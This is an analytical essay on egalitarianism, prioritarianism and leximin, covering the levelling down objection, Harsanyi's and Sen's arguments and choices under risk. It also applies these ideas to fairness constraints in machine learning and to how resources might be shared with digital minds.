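Moderates never recommend levelling down, but they still think it is better in one respect. Some of them reply that only the overall verdict matters. Parfit (2012) rejected this reply, because a theory can also have implausible implications about which facts make outcomes better. If a theory implied that an outcome is slightly better when more people are born on a Tuesday, we would reject the theory even if other considerations always outweighed this one. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) also criticises the moderate position, but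 as an account of what we ought to do, arguing that treating equality as one value among several does not adequately answer the charge that egalitarians must sometimes level down.

Being moderate also limits how much equality can matter. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues for such a limit under one measure of inequality. The idea is easiest to see if inequality is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. In a population of n, taking one unit from the best-off person narrows n − 1 gaps by a unit each. The penalty per unit of inequality must therefore be below 1/(n − 1), or levelling down would sometimes be an improvement overall. With a penalty that small, a gain to the worst-off person always counts for less than twice as much as the same gain to the person in the middle. Prioritarians, by contrast, can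 raise γ as far as they like without ever favouring levelling down.

### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect and doesn't find this absurd. He thinks people who are worse off than others have a complaint, and that an outcome is unfair to the extent that people have such complaints. Moving from (2, 9) to (2, 3) leaves the worse-off person 1 unit behind instead of 7, so it makes the outcome less unfair, even if it is bad overall.

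In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan. It holds that one outcome can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. If this is true, levelling down has nothing in its favour.

Temkin's best-known counterexample to the Slogan is the non-identity problem. A woman can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. Nobody else is affected. Having the unhappy child seems worse, but it isn't worse for either child, because the unhappy one would otherwise never have existed and the happy one never will. The Slogan therefore implies, implausibly, that having the unhappy child is not worse. Temkin also thinks the Slogan conflicts with values such as freedom, rights, virtue and desert.

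The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two replies by Holtug. One is that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. Suppose four people are at (1, 1, 5, 5) in one outcome and (3, 7, 10, 15) in another. Their levels are closer together in the first outcome, but everyone is worse off, and the two people at the bottom are much worse off. Holtug finds it hard to believe that the first outcome is better in a way that matters to distributive justice, whose main concern is surely the worst off.

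His other reply revises the Slogan to allow for people who exist in only one of the outcomes. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, then having the happy child is better for that child, and the woman's decision to wait can make the outcome better. Levelling down still has nothing in its favour, because the same people exist either way and none of them gains. This version gives the right answer about the two children, but many philosophers doubt that existing can be better for someone than never existing.

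Other philosophers have defended the objection with and without the principle Temkin calls the Slogan. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* keeps the Slogan and argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood in terms of what is good for people, but equality of outcome can't. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) gives up the Slogan and distinguishes kinds of ideals that don't depend on anyone's being better off.

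Holtug's first reply seems more promising, since it needs no theory about people who might never exist. But Temkin can answer that (3, 7, 10, 15) appeals to us because we care about the worst off as well as about fairness, and that a gain in fairness is real even if the worst off lose. Refuting the Slogan wouldn't settle the matter in Temkin's favor either. It would show that something can matter without being good for anyone, but equality might not be one of those things.

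### The same ranking with an egalitarian justification

It is easy to find the measure of inequality that lets an egalitarian match a given prioritarian ranking. Consider square-root priority, in which g(u) = √u. This gives the same ranking as γ = 0.5. For any outcome, there is a level of well-being that would be exactly as good if everybody had it, which economists call the equally distributed equivalent. For (2, 9) it is

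((√2 + √9) / 2)² ≈ 4.87

Two people at 4.87 have a total of 9.74, which is 1.26 less than the actual total of 11. An egalitarian can call this difference the loss from inequality. For (2, 3), the total is 5 and the loss is only 0.05. Subtracting the loss from the total gives 9.74 for the first outcome and 4.95 for the second. Ranking outcomes this way matches the square-root ranking in every case.

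Someone who accepts the ranking for this reason must agree that levelling down improves something, because the cost of inequality falls from 1.26 to 0.05. A prioritarian can say that the person who drops from 9 to 3 has lost something of value and nothing has improved. For the prioritarian, the "cost of inequality" is only a by-product of giving more weight to gains at lower levels.

The levelling down objection is therefore about people's reasons, and you can't tell from a formula alone whether it applies. A legislator who only wants to know which policy to adopt can ignore the difference between a moderate egalitarian and a prioritarian who rank the policies the same way. So can a developer choosing a training objective, who mainly needs to know whether the objective ever favours the levelled-down result.

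### Equal error rates in machine learning

Many methods for making machine learning fair require a model to have the same error rate for different groups, and this can lead to levelling down. Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect a disease in two groups, each with 1,000 patients who have it. The model misses 80 cases in group A and 200 in group B. The hospital may need better data to find more of group B's cases, but it can equalize the error rates without better data by ignoring a random 13% of the correct alerts for group A. It would then miss 200 cases in each group, so 120 more people would go undiagnosed and nobody in group B would be better off.

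Now suppose that retraining could produce a third model, which misses 130 cases in group A and 160 in group B.

| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Total missed | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 200 | 280 | Standard training |
| Levelled down | 200 | 200 | 400 | Equal error rates |
| Retrained | 130 | 160 | 290 | Worst-group objective, leximin |

The worst-group objective also makes group A worse off, but it leads to 40 more cases being found in group B. If the retrained model were unavailable, the objective would rank the other two equally, just as maximin ranks (2, 9) and (2, 3) equally. Leximin would rank the current model higher.

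Even worse models can satisfy a demand for equality. *What is Fair?* (2019) points out that one common measure of unfairness adds up the gaps between each group's performance and the overall figure, and that this total is lowest when the model does no better than chance for anyone. The paper's own proposal rules out wasteful models, as minimax Pareto fairness does, but then makes the groups' shortfalls from their own best achievable results as equal as possible.

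In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), a fairness penalty on a model for photographs of celebrities reduced accuracy for every group, including the one that already had the worst results. This may be partly because the model memorised its training data, a problem that also held back early worst-group training. Memorisation leaves almost no gap between groups for the penalty to close.

Suppose a lender has to ensure that the same proportion of approved borrowers repay in each group. According to results cited in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the best rule for the lender may set an upper limit on an applicant's likelihood of repaying, as well as a lower one. The lender would then reject the applicants in one group who were most likely to repay, which does nothing for applicants in the other.

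Levelling down has also occurred in a system that people use every day. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to bring the mix of people who see each housing ad closer to the mix eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's new system switched on for one ad in each pair. The system reduced the mismatch. In the 18 pairs that tested for race, the mismatch was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%.

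Imana and colleagues counted how many people in each group saw one hair product ad. In four out of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw it under Meta's system (the groups were Black and white users in some comparisons, men and women in others). The sample is small, and each ad ran for only a day on a budget of $20. The settlement allows such drops because it counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. A better balance was therefore possible without reaching fewer people in both groups.

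### Ways to rule out levelling down

Critics of levelling down in machine learning argue that the field doesn't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify it. They recommend "minimum rate constraints", which set a standard a model must meet for every group. If the hospital required its model to find at least 820 of the 1,000 cases in each group, only the retrained model would pass. Making group A's results worse would never help a model pass, but the hospital would have to decide where to set the standard. If it required only 800, the current model would pass too, and the hospital would choose it because it misses fewer cases in total.

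*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. This prevents levelling down, but in the hospital it would also rule out the retrained model, because group A does worse with that model than with the current one. The baseline forbids every sacrifice by the better-served group, including those that help the worse-served one. Leximin forbids only the sacrifices that help nobody who is worse off, so it better suits someone who wants to give priority to the worst off.

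Limits on each group's results also protect only the groups that developers have thought of. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) examines a ranking system in which the gap between two groups can narrow because the group with fewer objections starts to have more. A cap on each group's objections prevents this for groups named in advance. The paper also proves that limiting the change for every kind of case, not just for group averages, keeps every subgroup within the same limits. That would cover people developers can't identify, such as the tax assistant's users with intellectual disabilities.

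Equal error rates can be defended as a duty to treat groups alike, without claiming that equality makes the outcome better. Parfit's objection doesn't apply to that view, though the hospital would still have to explain to 120 patients why it ignored correct alerts. Error rates also differ from well-being, so raising them for one group can make another group better off. If two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs, overlooking good candidates from one group leaves more jobs for the other, whereas missing a diagnosis usually benefits nobody.

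### Choices under risk

Prioritarians never favour levelling down when they know what will happen. Under uncertainty, however, they can prefer an option that is worse for everyone in expectation. Suppose one policy would guarantee two people 50 units of well-being each. Another would give one of them 81 units and the other 25, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Each person's expected well-being is 53 with the coin toss, so both have better prospects than under the guarantee. Preferring the guarantee therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it improves everyone's prospects.

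Prioritarians disagree about how to apply priority to such a choice. Ex post prioritarians average the priority-weighted scores of the possible outcomes. With square-root priority, the guarantee scores √50 + √50 = 14.14, and the coin toss scores √81 + √25 = 14 whichever way the coin lands. So they choose the guarantee, which violates ex ante Pareto.

Ex ante prioritarians first work out each person's expected well-being, then give priority to whoever has the worst prospects. They choose the coin toss, because √53 + √53 = 14.56. But they know the result will be either (81, 25) or (25, 81), and they rank both outcomes below (50, 50), so the option they choose is certain to turn out worse by their own ranking.

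If expected well-being measures how good a gamble is for a person, prioritarians can't avoid both problems. Neither can anyone else whose ranking satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, including supporters of leximin and many egalitarians. Utilitarians avoid both, but only because they don't care how a given total is distributed.

### Objections to the ex post view

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that ex post prioritarians go wrong even when only one person is involved. A patient called Anandi has an even chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and has to be treated before anyone knows which. A treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if she develops it and 7 if she develops the slight one. A treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second,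 but an ex post prioritarian using square roots would choose the first.

Now suppose that Bernard will develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and that doctors can treat only one of them. The ex post calculation is the same as for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that it overlooks an important difference, since Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims, while Anandi is only weighing her own possible futures.

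*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) discusses a case by Toby Ord that may be worse for the ex post view. One option gives two people an even chance of both being at 4 or both being at 100. The other puts one person at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. The gamble always leads to equality and gives both people better prospects, but ex post prioritarians with square-root priority still choose the certain, unequal outcome, because the square root makes them averse to risk as well as to low levels of well-being.

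Alexandrie points out that prioritarians can remove this aversion to risk by converting each outcome's score into its equally distributed equivalent before averaging. The table compares this version with the others, using square-root priority throughout. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Certain (50, 50) | Even chance of (81, 25) or (25, 81) | Even chance of (4, 4) or (100, 100) | Certain (36, 49) |
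|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 106 | 104 | 85 |
| Ex post | 14.14 | 14.00 | 12.00 | 13.00 |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 14.56 | 14.42 | 13.00 |
| Average equivalent | 50.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 42.3 |

The average equivalent gives the attractive answer in Ord's case, and it lets Anandi have the treatment with the higher expected well-being. It still violates ex ante Pareto in the coin-toss case. It also makes some choices depend on people whom they don't affect. If a woman living alone could have either a certain 50 or an even chance of 4 or 100, the rule would favour the gamble, 52 to 50. If there were also a man at 100 whatever she chose, the rule would favour the certain 50, 72.9 to 68.

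Some ex post prioritarians reply that priority applies only to conflicts between people, so they can let Anandi maximise her own expected well-being and still give priority to Bernard over Chimwala. Parfit proposed combining the ex post and ex ante views. Others defend the ex post answer for Anandi because they think a benefit to a child matters more in a future where the child is badly off than in one where the child is doing well.

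Holtug rejects the assumption that expected well-being is what ultimately matters. He thinks both morality and self-interest are concerned with what actually happens, and that probabilities only help us decide what to do when we don't know what will happen.

One could also deny that a gamble with higher expected well-being is better for the person who takes it. A cautious person might value prospects by the expected square root of well-being. An even chance of 81 or 25 is then worth 7, and a certain 50 is worth 7.07. The coin toss is worse for both people, so choosing the guarantee no longer conflicts with ex ante Pareto. This fully resolves the conflict only if people's caution about their own lives has exactly the same form as moral priority between people, and it isn't obvious why it should.

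The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Egalitarianism Is False*, blocks this reply by defining units of well-being so that an even chance of 100 is exactly as good for someone as a certain 50. But a prioritarian can answer that priority depends on how much better one life is than another, which units defined by gambles may not measure.

### Before anyone knows who will be disabled

The choice between these versions matters for people with low conversion rates. In Sen's example, suppose a government has to decide how to divide the 100 units before an accident that is equally likely to disable either person. Under the utilitarian division, the disabled person will get 20 units and have a well-being of 4.5, while the other will get 80 units and have a well-being of 17.9. Before the accident, each person's expected well-being is therefore 11.2. Under equal shares, the disabled person's well-being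 will be 7.1 and the other's 14.1, so each person's expected well-being is 10.6.

An ex ante prioritarian would choose the utilitarian division, however large γ was. Both people have the same prospects, so neither has priority, and the best policy is the one that maximises the total. That policy discounts the less capable person as much as utilitarianism does. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 would choose equal shares, as would someone who used the average equivalent. Both would violate ex ante Pareto, because the utilitarian division gives everyone better prospects than equal shares do.

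The ex ante view also gives different answers at different times. Once the accident has happened, no uncertainty is left, and an ex ante prioritarian with γ = 1 would want to switch to equal shares. If the government always switched, both people would expect 10.6 from the start, compared with 11.2 if it kept to its original policy. The ex ante view would give priority to someone certain to be disabled from the beginning, because that person's prospects would be worse than other people's throughout, but not to people who had the same chances as everyone else and were unlucky.

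## How much total benefit do these rules give up?

Favouring the worse off usually lowers the total. In Sen's example, equal shares give the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard 21.2 units of well-being between them, 5% less than the 22.4 under the utilitarian division. The loss rises quickly if one person's conversion rate is much lower than the other's. The table shows the percentage of the highest possible total lost under each rule, with two people and square-root returns as before.

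| Rule | Half the conversion rate | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 9% | 49% | 78% |
| Leximin | 20% | 80% | 98% |

At γ = 1, the loss in total benefit stays below 30% no matter how inefficient one person is, because the other still gets half the resource. Under leximin, the loss approaches 100% as that person becomes less efficient, because almost all of the resource goes to someone who can barely use it. Critics of absolute priority build their examples around such people.

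### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), John Harsanyi described several choices that he thought Rawls's difference principle, which he read as maximin applied to well-being, gets badly wrong. In the best-known case, two people have everything they need materially, and their society has a surplus that it can spend on only one of them. One has exceptional mathematical ability and longs to study higher mathematics. The other has a severe intellectual disability, and remedial training would help him very little, though he might get some minor satisfaction from learning to tie his shoelaces. Maximin requires society to pay for his training because he is worse off. Harsanyi thought that common sense would agree with utilitarianism that the money should go to the mathematics, which would produce a deeper and more intense satisfaction.

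He also gave a version with more people, in which a very expensive treatment could slightly improve the condition of one severely impaired person, but only if some of the most talented members of society went without higher education. Maximin would require the treatment no matter how many students lost their places.

Part of this argument has nothing to do with ability. If the worst-off person would gain little enough and someone else would lose enough, it seems wrong to put the small gain first. Suppose an expensive drug would relieve a man's constant, severe pain for one minute a year, and the same money would save a woman's sight. If he would be worse off than she is even if she went blind, maximin still requires buying the drug. One can find this unacceptable without thinking that her satisfactions are deeper than his.

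Harsanyi's own case also depends on an assumption about how much each person would gain. "Deeper" could mean that the mathematician's well-being would rise by more. That is relevant if true, but Harsanyi stipulates it, and people without disabilities are poor judges of how much disabled people enjoy their lives. A man who can dress himself for the first time may be proud of it every morning. "Deeper" could instead mean that the satisfactions of a powerful mind count for more even when they add no more to a person's well-being. That would be close to an explicit status weight, though attached to kinds of satisfaction rather than kinds of people.

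A prioritarian's verdict depends heavily on the figures. Suppose the mathematician would rise from 50 to 60. If the disabled man would rise only from 10 to 10.1, γ must be above about 2.7 for a prioritarian to favor the training. If he would rise from 10 to 12, any γ above 1 is enough. The case is therefore strong evidence against absolute priority but weak evidence against moderate priority, because a prioritarian who thinks the training would do more good than Harsanyi supposed can favor it without giving the man's interests absolute priority.

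Another of Harsanyi's examples doesn't require comparing satisfactions. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. Harsanyi said that the difference principle would give it to the cancer patient, who is obviously less fortunate. But this depends on judging people by their present condition. If well-being covers whole lives, and the patients are the same age and have had equally good lives so far, then whichever patient goes without the drug ends up equally badly off. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient, who has decades to gain. But if the cancer has already made one patient's life slightly worse than the other's, the objection applies again, because leximin gives the cancer patient a few more months and the healthy patient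 loses decades.

### Treating people as means

Rawls (1968), in *Distributive Justice*, gave a reason for refusing to trade the prospects of the worst off for larger gains to others. He drew on Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On Rawls's reading, a society treats a person as an end when it is willing to forgo gains that do nothing for his prospects, and as a means when it lowers his prospects so that people already better off can have more.

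A utilitarian can reply that everyone's well-being counts equally in the total, so everyone is treated as an end. Rawls accepted this as one way of understanding Kant but thought his own interpretation was stronger. In his view, utilitarianism treats people as ends by giving them equal weight, but also as means by letting some people's gains make up for other people's losses.

Harsanyi found this reading of Kant forced. To use someone as a means, he thought, is to use their body or mind for other people's purposes without their consent, as in a dangerous medical experiment. A society that spends its surplus on mathematics doesn't use the disabled man for anything. The same accusation could also be made against a society that pays for the disabled man's training, since it turns down the mathematician for someone else's benefit. Rawls could answer that only the disabled man is being asked to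 accept less for the benefit of someone better off. But that answer works only if being worse off gives a person's claim priority, which the appeal to Kant was supposed to support. It also doesn't explain why the amount at stake should make no difference.

Rawls also resisted the examples by arguing that his principles were not meant for "the small-scale situations of everyday life", and that lifeboat cases pose a different sort of problem. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that large-scale versions are easy to construct and that basic moral principles shouldn't change with the number of people involved. A national budget that divides money between special schools and universities raises the same question as his society of two.

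Rawls was more flexible about education than the example suggests. The difference principle permits spending more on the most gifted if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured, so a mathematician could have his course if his work would eventually help low-paid workers. Rawls also denied that education should be judged only by how much it raises productivity, because it also enables people to enjoy their culture, take part in its affairs and be secure in their own worth. But he identified the least favoured with unskilled workers, and his assumption that all citizens can cooperate leaves out Harsanyi's disabled man. The example is therefore a better objection to leximin applied to well-being than to the principle Rawls defended.

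Rawls also expected serious conflicts to be rare. He thought that in a "close-knit" society, raising the expectations of the better off continually improves the position of the worst off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, answered that this seems plainly false, since a government can cut income tax for high earners and welfare payments at the same time. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, some inequalities would remain, and people's interests would still conflict. And if everyone's well-being always rose together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, so Rawls would have gained nothing by rejecting utilitarianism.

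### "How much" and "how many"

Sen, who was not a utilitarian, complained that leximin takes no account of how much people stand to gain or lose. It ranks the levels (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1). In each case, choosing (3, 2) gives the worse-off person 1 more unit, but the other person loses 1 unit in the first case and 7 in the second.

His other complaint was that leximin puts the worst-off person's interests first no matter how many other people lose, whether one or a billion.

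Sen considered a weaker rule, leximin-2, which might seem to address the second complaint separately from the first. It requires following leximin only when exactly two people are affected. When more people are affected, it leaves the matter open, so a larger number of better-off people might outweigh one worse-off person.

But this compromise doesn't work. Sen proved in *On Weights and Measures* (1977) that, under two standard conditions, anyone who accepts leximin-2 has to accept leximin in full. The first condition, unrestricted domain, is that the rule must rank outcomes whatever people's levels of well-being are. The second, independence, is that the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how well off people are in those two outcomes.

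A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one person is at 1 and three others are at 11. A policy would raise the first person to 1.1 and lower each of the others to 10. Four people are affected, so leximin-2 doesn't apply directly. But the policy can be broken into steps that each affect only two people:

1. (1, 11, 11, 11) becomes (1.03, 10, 11, 11).
2. (1.03, 10, 11, 11) becomes (1.06, 10, 10, 11).
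3. (1.06, 10, 10, 11) becomes (1.1, 10, 10, 10).

Each step helps the worse off of the two people affected, so leximin-2 counts it as an improvement. If every step is an improvement, a consistent ranking must count the whole policy as an improvement too. The same reasoning works with a million people instead of three, because a gain of 0.1 can be divided into a million parts.

Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, extended the result to other ideas of equity. Under similar conditions, a society that settles every conflict between two people equitably in some sense must settle all larger conflicts equitably in the same sense. Tungodden, in *Hammond Equity*, derived leximin from an even weaker condition on two-person conflicts.

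Someone who wants numbers to count therefore has to reject leximin even in cases with only two people. Prioritarians reject it because they think the size of a gain matters. They would approve a step in the example only if the worst-off person gained enough from it, so they couldn't divide the gain of 0.1 into ever smaller parts.

### How many people balance one

Suppose a government can raise the worst-off person from 1 to 1.1, or raise some number of other people from 10 to 11. Both are increases of 10%, which makes the prioritarian comparison easy. In the Atkinson family, multiplying two levels of well-being by 10 multiplies the difference between their scores by 10^(1−γ), so

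g(11) − g(10) = 10^(1−γ) × (g(1.1) − g(1))

At γ = 1 the two gains count equally. At γ = 2 each better-off person's gain counts a tenth as much as the worst-off person's, even though it is ten times as large. In general, it takes

N = 10^(γ−1)

of the others to balance the worst-off person. That is 1 person at γ = 1, 10 people at γ = 2 and 100 people at γ = 3. Under leximin, no number is enough.

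A prioritarian would give up a finite amount of total benefit, but it can be very large. At γ = 3, the government should help the worst-off person even if 99 others would have gained a whole unit each, so society gives up 99 units so that one person can gain a tenth of a unit. To give a worse-off person a small gain, the same prioritarian will give up as much as 1,000 times that gain if the better-off people have ten times as much well-being, but only 8 times if they have twice as much. A prioritarian with a high γ therefore gives up little in a fairly equal society and a great deal in a very unequal one.

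### Trivial gains to many people

Some critics make the opposite objection, that prioritarians protect the worst off too little. Suppose the worst-off person's well-being would fall from 2 to 1, while many people at 100 would each gain 0.01. For any finite γ, enough of these gains would outweigh the loss. The table compares this with the previous case.

| γ | People rising from 10 to 11 who balance a rise from 1 to 1.1 | People rising from 100 to 100.01 who balance a fall from 2 to 1 |
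|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 37.5 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 234 billion |
| Leximin | No number | No number |

At γ = 5, it would take far more people than are alive today to outweigh the worst-off person's loss. But a prioritarian who chose γ = 5 for that reason would also have to deny a full unit to each of 9,999 people so that one person could gain a tenth of a unit. Raising γ weakens the objection that enough people can outweigh the worst-off person's loss, but it strengthens the objection that the rule gives up too much total benefit.

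Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, calls leximin's fault "Absolute Priority" and the prioritarian one "Numbers Win". He agrees with Matthew Adler that the prioritarian fault is easier to accept, partly because people's intuitions about very large numbers may be unreliable. Half a million gains of 0.01 add up to 5,000 units of well-being, and someone who pictures a single trivial gain is likely to underrate that total. Still, the person who loses half of their well-being would have a natural complaint, since no one who gains would notice much difference without the gain.

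### Why it is hard to avoid both charges

The dilemma isn't peculiar to prioritarian formulas. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, prove that no ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Priority.** When the worst off are very badly off and the best off are doing very well, a gain to one of the worst off outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are.
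- **Aggregation.** In a large enough population, a small enough loss to one person is outweighed by large enough gains to everyone else.
- **No cycles.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C isn't better than A.
- **Replication.** The ranking of two outcomes stays the same if both populations are copied the same number of times.

They illustrate the proof with a population of 500, with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose raising one poor person from 0 to 3 counts as an improvement under the priority condition, even though each rich person loses 1 unit. Repeating this for each of the 100 poor people leaves all the poor at 3 and all the rich at 100. Each step is an improvement, so the original outcome can't be better than the final one.

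Now take a population of five. Suppose the aggregation condition implies that one person at 0 and four at 200 is better than one at 3 and four at 100, since the one person loses only 3 units while the others gain 100 each. If we copy these five people a hundred times, the replication condition requires the ranking to stay the same. But the two enlarged populations are the original and final outcomes of the previous case, so the original outcome must be better after all. The proof works the same way with other figures.

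The sacrifice at each step looks small because it is compared with one poor person's gain. Over the whole sequence, the poor gain 300 units and the rich lose 40,000. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a similar result about what we are permitted to do. If an option is forbidden whenever one of these conditions favours an alternative, every option a person has can be forbidden.

### Thresholds, complaints and limits

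Each way out of the dilemma requires giving up or weakening one of the conditions. Rank weights that double at each step from the best off to the worst off violate the replication condition. With weights of 1 and 2, two people at (3, 10) score 16 and two at (5, 5) score 15, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. With two copies of each person and weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the unequal outcome scores 66 and the equal one 75, so the ranking reverses. The rule gives more priority to the worst off as the population grows. One could defend this on the grounds that more people are then at a disadvantage, but it is odd for the right policy for a town to change because an identical town joins it.

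Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing individual complaints. A person's complaint against an option is how much worse off it would leave them than the alternative, with extra weight for those who are worse off. The best option is the one whose largest complaint is smallest. The size of a loss matters, but the number of people with complaints matters only in ties. In Harsanyi's case, with square-root weights and the smaller gain for the disabled man, his complaint against paying for mathematics would be 0.02, and the mathematician's complaint against paying for the training would be 0.67.

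However, this method can rank options in a circle. With the same weights, (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). The third person's loss at each step from 25 to 17 to 15 is small enough to accept, but the combined loss is the largest complaint. We can avoid the circle by measuring everyone's complaint against the best they could get from any available option. The choice between two options can then depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose it. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable.

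Another possible rule is a lexical threshold, which gives absolute priority to everyone below a poverty line. Society first minimizes the total shortfall below the line, with extra weight for those furthest below it, and considers gains above the line only to break ties. Among the poor, both the size of gains and the number of people count, but no benefit to the rich can outweigh a loss to the poor. This rule satisfies every condition if the aggregation condition covers only gains to people who remain below the line.

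But absolute priority reappears at the threshold. A tiny gain to one person just below the line would justify bringing everybody else down to it. Nojoumian makes the same objection to the sufficiency view, which puts people who don't have enough first. On that view, if three people are at (20, 40, 40) and 30 is enough, giving the first person 0.1 is better than giving the other two 100 each.

As with a guarantee of basic capabilities, absolute priority would never end for people who can't reach the line. A society could instead try to minimise the number of people below the line, but it would then have no reason to help anyone it couldn't lift that far. With the line at 30, it would rather move someone from 29 to 30 than from 2 to 29.

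Nojoumian recommends a more limited compromise, a γ above 1, which caps the moral value of one person's gains. At γ = 2, for example, no gain to one person at 100 can outweigh a loss of more than about 0.01 to someone at 1. With this cap, even enormous benefits to a fixed number of people can't outweigh every serious loss, but small benefits still can if enough people receive them.

He supports this with a result by Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson. Suppose that a 1% gain to one person can't outweigh a 0.9% loss to another person at the same level. Then, on many prioritarian views, no benefit to one group can make up for a 10% loss to another group of the same size. In the Atkinson family, this modest-sounding premise holds only if γ is at least about 11. With γ that high, more than 10 billion people would have to rise from 10 to 11 to balance one person's rise from 1 to 1.1. Harsanyi's examples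 count against such a γ almost as strongly as against leximin. A γ slightly above 1 already provides the upper limit and gives up much less total benefit.

### Digital minds

In Harsanyi's cases and Sen's, those who gain most from resources are human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would happen if conscious machines could gain far more than any human, and call such a being a super-beneficiary. (A "super-patient" would be a being whose interests counted for more because of its higher moral status, which in this report's terms means a status weight above that of humans.) Nozick imagined a similar being in 1974, a "utility monster" that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Compared with such a being, an ordinary human would be in the position of Sen's disabled man, gaining less from the same resources.

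Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways digital minds could become so efficient. They might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. They wouldn't need food or housing. Evolution made human pleasures brief and easily dulled, but designers could make a machine's pleasures intense and lasting, or give it desires that are very easy to satisfy. Computers can also copy a mind quickly. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

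If such minds existed, a simple utilitarian view would require us to give them everything and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. The other rules would leave more to humans. The table gives the percentage of resources that would go to humans, assuming square-root returns, a fixed population, and digital minds that each have 1,000 times the human conversion rate.

| Rule | One digital mind per human | 1,000 per human | 1 million per human |
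|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.0001% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| γ = 0.5 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| γ = 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| γ = 2 | 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Leximin | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% |

When there are as many humans as digital minds, even moderate priority for the worst off protects humans well. Above γ = 1, the digital minds get less than half because they need so little to be well off. Copying the digital minds weakens this protection. At γ = 1 every individual gets the same amount, so the human share shrinks as digital minds multiply. With a billion digital minds for each human, even leximin would leave humans with only 0.1%.

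Shulman and Bostrom see the same problem in proposals for a universal basic income. If digital minds qualified for it, an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest society could limit reproduction, for example by requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for its needs. They think people would accept similar limits on themselves if humans could have a baby every few minutes. For humans, such limits could matter more than the choice of γ.

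The table also assumes that digital minds would be better off than humans, but some might not be. Companies might delete minds as soon as newer versions became available. If dying early is a serious deprivation, these short-lived minds could be the worst off, and leximin would then require lengthening their lives before helping humans.

Priority also protects existing humans more than it protects humanity's future. FSH, a postdoctoral researcher at Hong Kong University, imagines that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. With square-root priority, a human with a well-being of 1 adds 1 to the total score, while the ten digital minds add 10 each, or 100 in total. Each replacement therefore raises the score, until no humans are left. If existing humans starved to make room, their losses would count heavily against the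 change. But if digital minds took the place of humans who would otherwise have been born, nobody would be made worse off, and the prioritarian would have no objection.

FSH proposes to avoid this by applying priority to each group's total well-being, so that a further unit counts for less as the total rises. If digital minds turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and each group's total is proportional to its resources, square-root priority gives humans 0.1% of the resources and logarithmic priority gives them half. Making more copies of the digital minds doesn't reduce the human share under either rule.

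The result depends on how we divide beings into groups. If every individual is a separate group, the result is ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, humans have no special protection. FSH suggests using groups that help explain large differences in well-being. People with severe cognitive impairments would probably qualify as a group. But a small group has a low total, so each of its members would have a stronger claim than an equally badly off person in a larger group, which is hard to justify.

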